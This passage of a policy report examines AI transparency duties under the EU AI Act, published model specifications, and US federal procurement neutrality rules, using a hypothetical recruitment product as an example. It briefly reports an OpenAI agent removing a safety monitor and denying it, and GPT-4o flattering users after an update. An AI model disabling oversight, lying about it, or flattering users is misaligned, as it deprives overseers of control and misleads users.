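Annex IV requires the vendor to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", which is almost the same phrase as in Annex XI. The vendor must also describe the system's general logic and the reasons for its key design choices, including any assumptions about the people it will assess. The list in Article 13 does not include any of this. The table compares the four documents.

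| | Annex XI file | Annex XII file | Annex IV file | Article 13 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Developer | Developer | System provider | System provider |
| Who receives it | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Companies that build on the model | National authorities, on request, and any outside assessor | Deployer |
| What the model or system is designed to optimise for | Included | Not listed | Included | Not listed |
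| Reasons for design choices | Included | Not listed | Included | Not listed |
| Training data | Type, origin, quantity, selection and curation | Type, origin and curation | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning, where relevant | Relevant information, when appropriate |
| Bias | Methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data, where applicable | Not listed | Measures of potentially discriminatory impact, with test reports; accuracy for specific groups | Known or foreseeable risks to fundamental rights; performance for specific groups, when appropriate |

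Regulators can therefore find out what each builder was aiming for, but neither builder has to include this in the document it writes for its customer.

The instructions must also set out the human oversight measures and any changes to the product that the vendor has already planned. They must include, where applicable, information that helps the employer interpret the output, and describe any features that help explain it. An employer could learn from the instructions that a score of 70 means a close match to the job advertisement, but not necessarily that the model gives higher scores to letters written in a certain style.

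The vendor may not know that either. It can describe what it built, such as a prompt telling the model to compare each CV with the advertisement, and it must explain how it used or modified another company's model. An authority that reads "the system optimises for fit with the job description" would learn what the vendor intended, but the underlying model could still favour particular universities or phrases.

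A contract could narrow this gap. Under Article 25(4), the vendor of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs from the supplier to comply fully with the Act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* preserves the 2024 wording, which covered suppliers of systems, tools, services, components and processes. The current wording, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, adds "AI model" to the list, so a model developer can no longer argue that it supplies none of these things.

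The omnibus also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) subject to the same maximum fines as breaches of Article 26. The vendor could use the agreement to ask for test results by demographic group, or for notice before the developer replaces the model, but it still has to negotiate for them. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. According to the Act's preamble, suppliers need not compromise their trade secrets.

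Accuracy figures also need careful reading, because the Act requires the vendor to declare the product's level of accuracy and the metrics it used but does not prescribe a metric for recruitment. Suppose the vendor measures how often the product agrees with recruiters' past decisions. If those recruiters preferred younger applicants, a product that copied them would look highly accurate. Annex IV requires the vendor to explain why its metrics are appropriate, but that explanation goes in the file for the authorities, so the employer would have to work out the problem from the name of the metric.

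Vendors of recruitment systems assess their own compliance, and no outsider has to check the Annex IV file before the product goes on sale. According to the European Parliament and Council, the rules on outside assessors currently apply only to biometric systems among the listed high-risk uses. Authorities can request the file later. Since the 2026 amendments, public bodies that enforce equality law can also ask the market surveillance authority for such documents, and the authority must obtain them from the vendor or the employer where necessary.

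Small and medium-sized vendors can provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission has to design. The omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, companies that have recently outgrown the medium-sized category. A shorter form would save work, but it could leave authorities with less detail about these vendors' products.

Outsiders will be able to read some of these documents. The vendor must register its product in an EU database, with a short description of the data it uses and its "operating logic", and must upload the instructions for use. Most of the database is public, although the Act makes exceptions for policing, migration and critical infrastructure. A rejected applicant who knows which product ranked her could therefore read the same instructions her prospective employer received.

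### What the employer must do

Under Article 26, the employer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system and tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace. Applicants have a separate right to notice under Article 26(11).

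Monitoring can require the deployer to send information back to the vendor. If the logistics company has reason to think that the product may endanger people's fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the vendor and the market surveillance authority and stop using the product. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so if the company finds that a malfunction led it to discriminate unlawfully against women, it must report this immediately, first to the vendor and then to the authorities. But the Act does not specify a test for finding such discrimination. An employer that follows vague instructions to "review outputs regularly" might read several hundred rankings without noticing a gap of 2 percentage points.

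The employer must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. A recruitment log might therefore show that the product ranked a CV on 3 March without including the prompt or the score. The employer could also delete even a complete log before an applicant complains, which is less likely under Colorado's three-year rule.

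Some deployers must also assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must carry out the assessment, but the logistics company does not have to do so for its recruitment product unless it provides a public service.

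The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight measures, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, and a deployer that is a public body must also publish a summary through the EU database. The deployer must take into account the information it received under Article 13 when it identifies the risks. If the vendor's instructions leave out one of the system's preferences, the assessment might leave it out too, unless the deployer runs its own tests.

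The 2026 amendments make such tests easier to run lawfully. To check whether a ranking favours one ethnic group, an employer may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems and models. Sensitive data may be used only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Those using it must also restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a does not require anyone to look for bias.

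### When a deployer becomes a provider

An employer can take on all the vendor's duties without meaning to. Article 25(1) treats a deployer as the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in such a way that it becomes high-risk.

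A recruitment agency that sells the vendor's product under its own brand is in the first situation, although its contract with the vendor may divide the work differently. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Entering a job requirement in a field the vendor supplied for it should not count. Retraining the model on the company's own hiring records probably would, unless the vendor had planned for it.

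The third situation is the easiest to enter by accident. If the logistics company uses a general chatbot to rank CVs, it has probably changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. It would then have to write the Annex IV file, including a description of what the system is designed to optimise for. It would also have to assess, register and monitor the system, even though it cannot see how the chatbot works.

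In these situations, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but Article 25(2) requires it to help the new provider. The 2024 wording required only cooperation, necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and "other assistance". The 2026 wording keeps these terms and adds that, where relevant, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing and validation. The information about limitations and the test access are the most useful for explaining a model's preferences. A known tendency to mark down applicants with career breaks would be a limitation, and the company could use test access to look for others.

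However, a supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 text released such a supplier from "the obligation to hand over the documentation". The 2026 text adds the obligation to cooperate, so the supplier can clearly refuse both. The omnibus also strengthened the duty to help, and breaches now carry large fines, so the maker of a general chatbot has good reason to ban high-risk uses in its terms. The logistics company would then have all of a provider's duties and no right to help under Article 25(2).

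This is hard on the company, but there is some justification for it. The supplier told customers not to use the chatbot in this way, and a company that cannot document a hiring tool perhaps should not use one. The exception also applies only to Article 25(2). If the company builds its own tool on the underlying model instead of repurposing the finished chatbot, it becomes one of the companies for which the developer must prepare the Annex XII file.

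### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts developers of some open-source models from preparing the Annex XI and Annex XII files. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others access, use, change and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A downloadable model whose licence forbids modification would not qualify, and neither would any model with systemic risk. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

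A vendor that chooses an open model goes without the Annex XII file but has the model itself. It can test a fixed copy as often as it likes, using pairs of CVs that differ in one detail, and would learn far more about its own use this way than from the file. However, it would have to pay for the tests, and it cannot learn from the weights what the developer was trying to achieve. The exemption does not reduce the vendor's own duties, so if the product is high-risk, the vendor still has to write the Annex IV file and the instructions.

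A vendor that modifies an open model enough to become the provider of the modified version must document the modification, but not the original developer's work. The contract rule in Article 25(4) exempts open-source tools and components but expressly not general-purpose models, so the developer of an open model would seem to need a written agreement with each vendor that uses it in a high-risk product. Many vendors will only have downloaded the model and accepted its standard licence, and the Act does not make clear whether that is enough.

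### What Article 50 covers

Article 50 applies to many AI systems that are not high-risk, but its duties are about making people aware that they are dealing with AI. Providers must design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorization on them, and must label deepfakes. They must also disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

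Article 50's disclosure duties do not extend to a model's preferences. A travel company with a booking chatbot has to make sure customers know it is a chatbot, but Article 50 does not require anyone to reveal that it recommends one hotel chain more often than its rivals. Similarly, if the screening vendor added an automated interviewer, applicants would have to know that they were talking to a machine, but not what kind of answer it preferred.

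### Dates and enforcement

AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator, gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments took effect. That was six days before most of the Act began to apply. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Article 50; the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
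| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 11, 13, 25, 26 and 27 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 11, 13, 25 and 26 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts |

Article 53 has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the Act requires only the developer's two files from this chain of documents. The vendor does not yet have to write the Annex IV file or the instructions, nor does the employer have to keep logs under Article 26.

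Many products will escape the vendor's duties for longer because Article 111(2) exempts existing products as long as their design does not change significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarify that this exception covers a type of product, not just the copies already sold. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its screening product before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Keeping the product identical may be difficult, because developers regularly retire old language models. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change, particularly if it alters how the product ranks people.

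Because of this timetable, there has been little enforcement by which to judge the system. Authorities cannot yet enforce the recruitment duties in Articles 11, 13, 25, 26 and 27. The Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaching Article 53 only four months ago, although the duties took effect earlier.

The omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for enforcement, with some exceptions, when a system's provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. The Office can then order the company to explain the system and provide access to it. If a large AI developer sold its own screening product, a single regulator could examine both the model and the product. When a separate vendor makes the product, as in the example, a national authority supervises the vendor and the AI Office supervises the developer, so each regulator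 initially has only part of the explanation.

### An older duty on American banks

US bank supervisors placed a similar duty on buyers long before the AI Act. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to apply the same principles to models they bought as to models they built. Banks were to get evidence from the vendor of how the model was developed, test results, and a clear statement of its limitations. The supervisors accepted that vendors might keep some details secret, but still expected banks to test the model for their own purposes, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and document and justify any changes they made. They also advised banks to know enough about a bought model to cope if the vendor withdrew it. The guidance dealt mainly with models that produce numbers, such as estimates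 of credit losses, and with whether they were sound rather than whom they favoured. But it gave banks a reason to demand documents before buying a model, and to run their own tests when the documents fell short.

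## Disclosing how the developer intends the model to behave

Besides passing files to its customers, a developer can publish its model specification, a description of how it intends the model to behave. The vendor, the employer, a regulator and a rejected applicant can then all read the same text without having to negotiate for it.

Suppose the logistics company notices that its screening product gives lower scores to applicants who mention trade union work. The company can't tell from the scores alone whether the developer intended this or never noticed it. But if the developer has written that the model should not take political sides unless asked, the company knows the lower scores are a fault and can press the vendor to correct it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar rule in OpenAI's current specification, which says the model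 may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), an article for TIME, that developers should publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave, whether because of regulation, voluntary commitments or industry standards. The two had disagreed about a California safety bill that the governor had just vetoed. They gave three reasons for publishing the documents. First, users could tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour, and researchers could collect and study the unintended cases. Second, problems in a public document, as in open-source code, would probably be found and fixed sooner. Third, people deserve to know what goals and principles powerful systems are trained to follow,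 "as a matter of basic democratic rights".

Ball and Kokotajlo considered the democratic reason the most important. It is also the hardest to rebut with evidence about how models behave, because the public has an interest in what a company is trying to do even if it fails. The argument about telling faults from design choices is more useful to an employer, but it requires a document detailed enough to settle the employer's particular case.

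OpenAI makes a similar argument for its own specification in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company wrote that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does before they can raise concerns about fairness. Publishing a specification should also take fairly little extra work if the developer already uses it internally, as OpenAI does to coordinate its research, product, legal and policy staff.

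Publishing the text also lets outsiders see and criticize changes in what the developer intends. When OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compared it with the old one line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He found that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, and had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. He objected to both changes, and complained that many of the new examples had obvious answers and so gave little guidance on hard cases.

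### Measure 7.1 of the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns what some developers already do into a commitment. Its safety and security chapter, which contains this commitment, covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under point 4 of Measure 7.1, a developer that signs must describe the model's principles, how it prioritizes among principles and instructions, and the topics it refuses, and must provide the system prompt.

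The description is part of a Model Report that developers send to the AI Office. EU confidentiality rules apply to what the Office receives, and the code asks developers to publish a summary only if this is needed to address systemic risks. The measure therefore does not directly help the logistics company or the rejected applicant. Developers also do not have to sign the code. Those that do not sign must show the Commission by other means that they comply with the Act, and the Commission expects them to explain how, for instance by comparing their measures with a code.

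Measure 7.1 leaves much unspecified. Alan Chan, a researcher at the non-profit institute GovAI, tried to work out what it requires in a March 2026 brief. He started from the requirement's purpose, which he took to be helping the AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards match the risks its model poses. A specification can serve that purpose in two ways. Developers sometimes use the text as a safeguard, by training the model on it or giving it to the model as instructions. It also provides a baseline, so that a developer can recognise when the model departs from it and intervene.

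This purpose determines how much detail the code requires. In Chan's view, a developer must include every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. A rule against helping people obtain chemical or nuclear weapons is too vague, because it leaves unclear whether the model may give general facts about them. A rule against providing any information about building them, even general facts, is short but clear enough.

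Chan applied the same test to conflicts between principles. He counted more than 30 principles in OpenAI's specification, and even 30 form 435 pairs that might conflict. Writing a rule for each pair would be an enormous job, so he argued that developers need to address only conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk. His examples include conflicts between honesty and withholding dangerous information, and between a user's instructions and instructions hidden in a web page that the model reads.

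Chan concluded that a developer must supply the system prompt for each of its own products that uses the model. Otherwise the AI Office could miss something important. For example, the prompt for xAI's Grok 4 chat assistant included an instruction to take a non-partisan view when a user tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question. The prompt for customers who used Grok 4 through its programming interface (API) had no such instruction.

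The requirement generally doesn't cover prompts written by vendors and deployers. A developer cannot reasonably foresee them before releasing the model, and the companies that write them usually don't count as providers of a model with systemic risk, so they have little reason to sign the code. A complete report to the AI Office could therefore leave out the vendor's instruction to value "immediate availability" and anything the logistics company added.

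Chan's reading has no official standing, but it shows that Measure 7.1 may require little disclosure about recruitment. The code singles out systemic risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a specification need only cover behaviour relevant to risks on that scale, a developer could leave out how its model should treat job applicants and still keep its commitment.

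### A deployer's instruction against a user's interest

The documents that developers publish voluntarily cover far more everyday behaviour. Microsoft published one in September 2026, and *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) describes developers around the world beginning to do the same. It also notes that there is little independent guidance on how to write one. The documents differ considerably in form, as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI show.

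Suppose the logistics company adds a chatbot to its careers page and instructs it not to discuss human review of rejections. A rejected applicant then asks the chatbot whether a person can review her case. OpenAI would call the logistics company a "developer" and Anthropic would call it an "operator". Both terms mean a business that builds on an AI company's model.

OpenAI settles such conflicts with what it calls a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the model subject to both. The chatbot should therefore normally follow the company's restriction. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version, although OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation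 of the whole text around five values.

A business would find it harder to justify instructing the model to tell the applicant that no review exists. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, so a business seems to have some room to depart from it. But OpenAI also has hard rules that no business or user can change, and these cover violations of the law. A false statement about a legal right could well break the law.

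Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explained principles and judgement. Claude should follow an operator's unusual restriction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, much as a new employee would. Operators may limit or adjust Claude's help to users, but may not turn Claude against them. If a restriction prevents Claude from helping the applicant, Claude should tell her so, even if it doesn't say why, so that she can ask elsewhere. An operator can't authorise Claude to deceive her with false information.

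xAI took a different route with Grok 4 and published the system prompts themselves. GovAI places these between a bare list of ideals and OpenAI's detailed text, because they name specific prohibited activities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, but add no explanations or sample answers. They contain no general rule for a dispute between a business and its users. A reader of the prompts knows some of the exact words the model received, but would have to test the careers chatbot to find out what it did.

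| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution | xAI's Grok 4 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Ranked rules and defaults, with examples | Explained principles and a few fixed rules | The instructions given to the model |
| Restriction on discussing human review | The company's instruction prevails, within hard rules | Claude complies but says there is something it can't help with | No general rule |
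| What a deployer may change | Defaults such as tone, format and point of view | Default behaviour, and how far users may adjust it | Not set out |
| What a deployer may not change | Hard rules on safety and legality | Basic protections for users, and Anthropic's own limits | Safety instructions |

A deployer can use the first two documents to find out which tendencies are its own responsibility. If an OpenAI model argues for one point of view because a business told it to, the business made that choice with the developer's permission. The Grok prompts are less helpful here, and the differences between them could mislead a careless reader. A company using the API that relied on the chat assistant's prompt would have wrongly assumed that its own model had been told to be non-partisan.

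None of the three documents deals so directly with the original screening product. The rejected applicant never talks to the model, which assesses her CV on someone else's instructions. She is a third party, so the rules about operators and users don't protect her as they protect someone using the careers chatbot. General principles might protect her. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's new value of "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and Anthropic wants Claude to be considerate towards people it does not act for. An employer could cite those principles if the model treats applicants badly, but they don't cover whether an eight-month gap on a CV should count against someone.

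### What American law asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when it releases the model. The report includes the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments.

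An intended use, such as "answering business questions", is different from an intended behaviour, such as "give the user an honest answer even when it is unwelcome". A developer can meet SB 53's requirements without publishing a model specification. The act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a false claim that a model treats job applicants equally would fall outside that ban. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on severe harms, using safety frameworks and incident reports. Congress could still override both acts.

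The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, comes much closer to what Ball and Kokotajlo wanted. It would protect developers from some civil lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work for clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, keep both up to date, and tell the professionals about known limitations. The developer could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify withholding them.

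The bill offers developers protection in exchange for disclosure, and a developer that preferred secrecy could go without the protection. A personnel manager who ranks CVs would probably not count as a professional under the bill. Federal agencies can already ask for system prompts when they buy language models, but this does not help private employers.

US authorities can also hold developers to their statements under general consumer law, which lets them act against deceptive commercial claims. But a specification mostly describes aims. OpenAI states that it is not claiming its models already behave perfectly, and that its specification usually describes the behavior it is aiming for up to three months ahead. A regulator who found a model breaking one of these rules would still have to show that the company had misled people about its intentions or results. Some firmer promises in the specification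 would be easier to enforce, such as OpenAI's commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT.

### How closely models follow their specifications

Researchers have found many cases in which a model does not do what its specification requires, and many in which the specification does not settle what the model should do.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps in model specs. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two respectable values. One asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, which sets business success against social equity. They put the requests to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favoured each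 value. The scores diverged significantly between models on more than 70,000 requests.

Models from different companies may behave differently because the companies intend them to, so the more revealing test compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's own specification. On requests where the models disagreed strongly, they broke the specification together 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. In these cases, some rules contradicted each other, and others could reasonably support opposite answers. The AI models that graded the answers also disagreed about which ones complied. The researchers deliberately made the requests difficult, so the results do not show how often ordinary users run into such problems. But choosing between applicants also involves trading off legitimate aims, such as experience against potential, and a specification may leave the model to decide how to weigh them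 without saying so.

*SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, tested adherence more directly. It extracted more than 100 statements about behaviour from published specifications, generated requests to test each one, and used AI models to judge the answers from 16 models made by six developers. It focused on whether a developer's model followed the developer's rules according to that developer's own judging model. This is a low bar, since the judge might share the blind spots of the model it is judging, but the study still found inconsistencies, with gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent between developers.

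OpenAI has since published a larger test of its own, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It uses 596 short conversations, written with help from AI models, to test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one conversation, a business has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model passes if it gives one. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant only if its median score was 6 or 7.

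| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be an accident of which conversations the researchers chose. Smaller differences deserve more caution. If *p* is the share of compliant answers and *n* the number of conversations, the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might typically move the result, is

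√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error for a score of 88 per cent on 596 conversations is about 1.3 percentage points, so the fall from 89 to 87 per cent between the two most recent "Thinking" models could easily be noise. Part of the earlier rise may have occurred because the test judged older models by rules that OpenAI wrote or changed after training them. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and also scored highest. People checked the grading instructions against sample answers, which should catch crude errors, but perhaps not a slight bias towards answers in the grader's own style.

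An employer can't read these figures as the chance that a model will treat an applicant properly. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how people actually use the models. The test averages fewer than three conversations per clause, and most are simple, everyday ones. It also predates the October 2026 rewrite.

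The design is also limited for recruitment because the grader judges one answer at a time, while a preference between groups may appear only when someone compares answers. Suppose two applicants have identical CVs apart from their names, and the model recommends an interview for one but not the other. Either answer might be acceptable on its own. A model could therefore score very well on such a test and still have the kind of gap that Gao and colleagues found with their pairs of candidates.

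### Why a model departs from the text

OpenAI gives reasons why its models do not fully match its specification. Training can lag behind a new version of the specification, or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training process can cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently when the situation changes. Constantin reports that in October 2026, OpenAI repeated that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of the specification. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

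The lag is a practical problem for deployers, which often keep using a model for some time after the specification has changed. OpenAI revised its specification in October and December 2025 and again in August and October 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the August revision, which clarified how a model should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about its capabilities and limits. An employer using a model released in July could not assume that OpenAI had trained it on that section. To explain a decision later, the employer would need a record of the model version and the version of the specification current at the time.

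When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the specification, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the specification. Changing the specification is sometimes right, because experience can show that a rule was bad. But a company could also be tempted to rewrite the specification to make a fault look like a design choice. Publishing dated versions at least lets outsiders notice such changes.

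### GPT-4o and Grok

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas. The specification already prohibited sycophancy, so users who complained could point to a rule the model was breaking. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

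The episode partly supports the argument for publication. OpenAI could hardly defend the flattery as a matter of taste when its own rules forbade it. But the rule did not prevent the flattery or expose it before release, and was useful only once people had noticed the behaviour and compared it with the rule. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the results it did have looked good.

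xAI's difficulties in the same year concerned the instructions themselves. In May 2025, its Grok chatbot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, against its policies and values, and it began to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could review them. Publication did not prevent a worse failure that July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a change to code that fed into the chatbot, which had left old instructions active for 16 hours.

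A published prompt is therefore good evidence only if it matches the one in use. GovAI suggests that the AI Office ask developers to confirm that their prompts are up to date and to document any controls against unauthorised changes. A deployer could ask its vendor for the same assurance, along with a dated record of every change. A hiring system could rank several hundred applicants in 16 hours with the wrong instructions.

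## Evidence of neutrality demanded by government buyers

The third letter to the logistics company came from a federal agency that buys its freight-tracking assistant and wants evidence that the underlying model has no political slant. The agency can ask for this because it is a customer. No other demand on companies that use AI comes as close to a direct question about a model's preferences.

President Trump set out the government's case in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed in July 2025. The order assumes that Americans will rely on AI to learn and find information, and that developers who build social agendas into a model can make its answers less accurate. In one of its examples, an image model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Someone who asks for a picture of a Viking has not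 asked for that change and may not know the developer caused it.

A public agency has reasons to care about a model's neutrality that a private customer lacks. People who dislike a commercial chatbot can switch to another, but a veteran who asks a government chatbot about benefits gets whichever model the agency bought. Taxpayers of every party pay for that model, and its answers carry the agency's authority. The agency can insist on neutrality much as a court can insist that an interpreter add nothing to testimony, even if the additions would be true. The order applies this reasoning only to government purchases and states that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

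### The two principles

The order requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". This exception makes the rule close to a ban on hidden judgements. The order also instructed the White House budget office to let vendors satisfy the transparency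 part of this principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A developer that publishes its specification has therefore already disclosed some of the material it can use to comply.

The word "intentionally" would allow a vendor to say truthfully that nobody encoded a political judgement, yet supply a model that favours one political side because of its training data. The agency would need measurements to detect the bias.

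### What agencies must request, and what vendors must disclose

The budget office's memorandum, M-26-04, turned the principles into instructions for buyers in December 2025. As Vought sets them out, an agency must request four things from anyone selling it a language model:

- the acceptable use policy, which the developer usually writes
- a model card, system card or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials and guides
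- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

The logistics company could probably assemble this in an afternoon by downloading the developer's policy and model card, attaching its own user guide and giving the agency an email address. None of these documents would have to mention politics. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the memorandum sets no minimum level of detail for model cards, and reports that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

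An agency can ask for more. The table shows the main optional items and where the logistics company would have to look for them.

| Subject | What the agency may request | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Steps that affected how factual the outputs are; any training abroad, and in which country | Developer |
| System prompts | Instructions for answering when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation | Developer, and the logistics company for its own prompt |
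| Filters | The types of output they restrict | Developer, and the logistics company for any it added |
| Bias tests | Results and methods, such as pairs of prompts on political topics | Whoever ran the tests |
| Foreign rules | Changes made to comply with another government's regulations | Developer |
| Resellers' changes | Prompts, filters, fine-tuning and other controls that the seller added | Logistics company |

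Under the request about foreign rules, if a developer changed its model to comply with EU law, a US agency could ask it to describe the change as possible evidence of bias.

The memorandum binds agencies, not vendors, so a vendor breaks no law by declining to supply its bias tests. It may lose the sale, however, because the agency must obtain enough information to determine whether the model complies. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that the memorandum does not prohibit the purchase of any particular model.

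Agencies should identify the relevant contract requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which helps them terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies for knowingly making false claims for government money. Crowell & Moring list liability under that act among the risks for vendors. The logistics company would take on more risk by promising that its assistant was neutral without having tested it than by passing on the developer's results and explaining their limits.

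The memorandum recognises that companies that resell or build on someone else's model may have less information than the developer, and that what they can provide depends on the developer's willingness to help. An agency must still ask about a model inside a larger product, such as the freight assistant, but it can adjust its questions to the product's purpose. The memorandum gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality. The same seems true of a freight tracker, since most users will want to know where a container is.

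The requirements do not cover national security systems. Agencies do not have to apply them to models they acquire under a free, open-source licence, though they should check such models before use. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director extends it.

### Policies and contracts in 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) followed on 8 May and set mandatory documentation standards and contract safeguards for the whole department.

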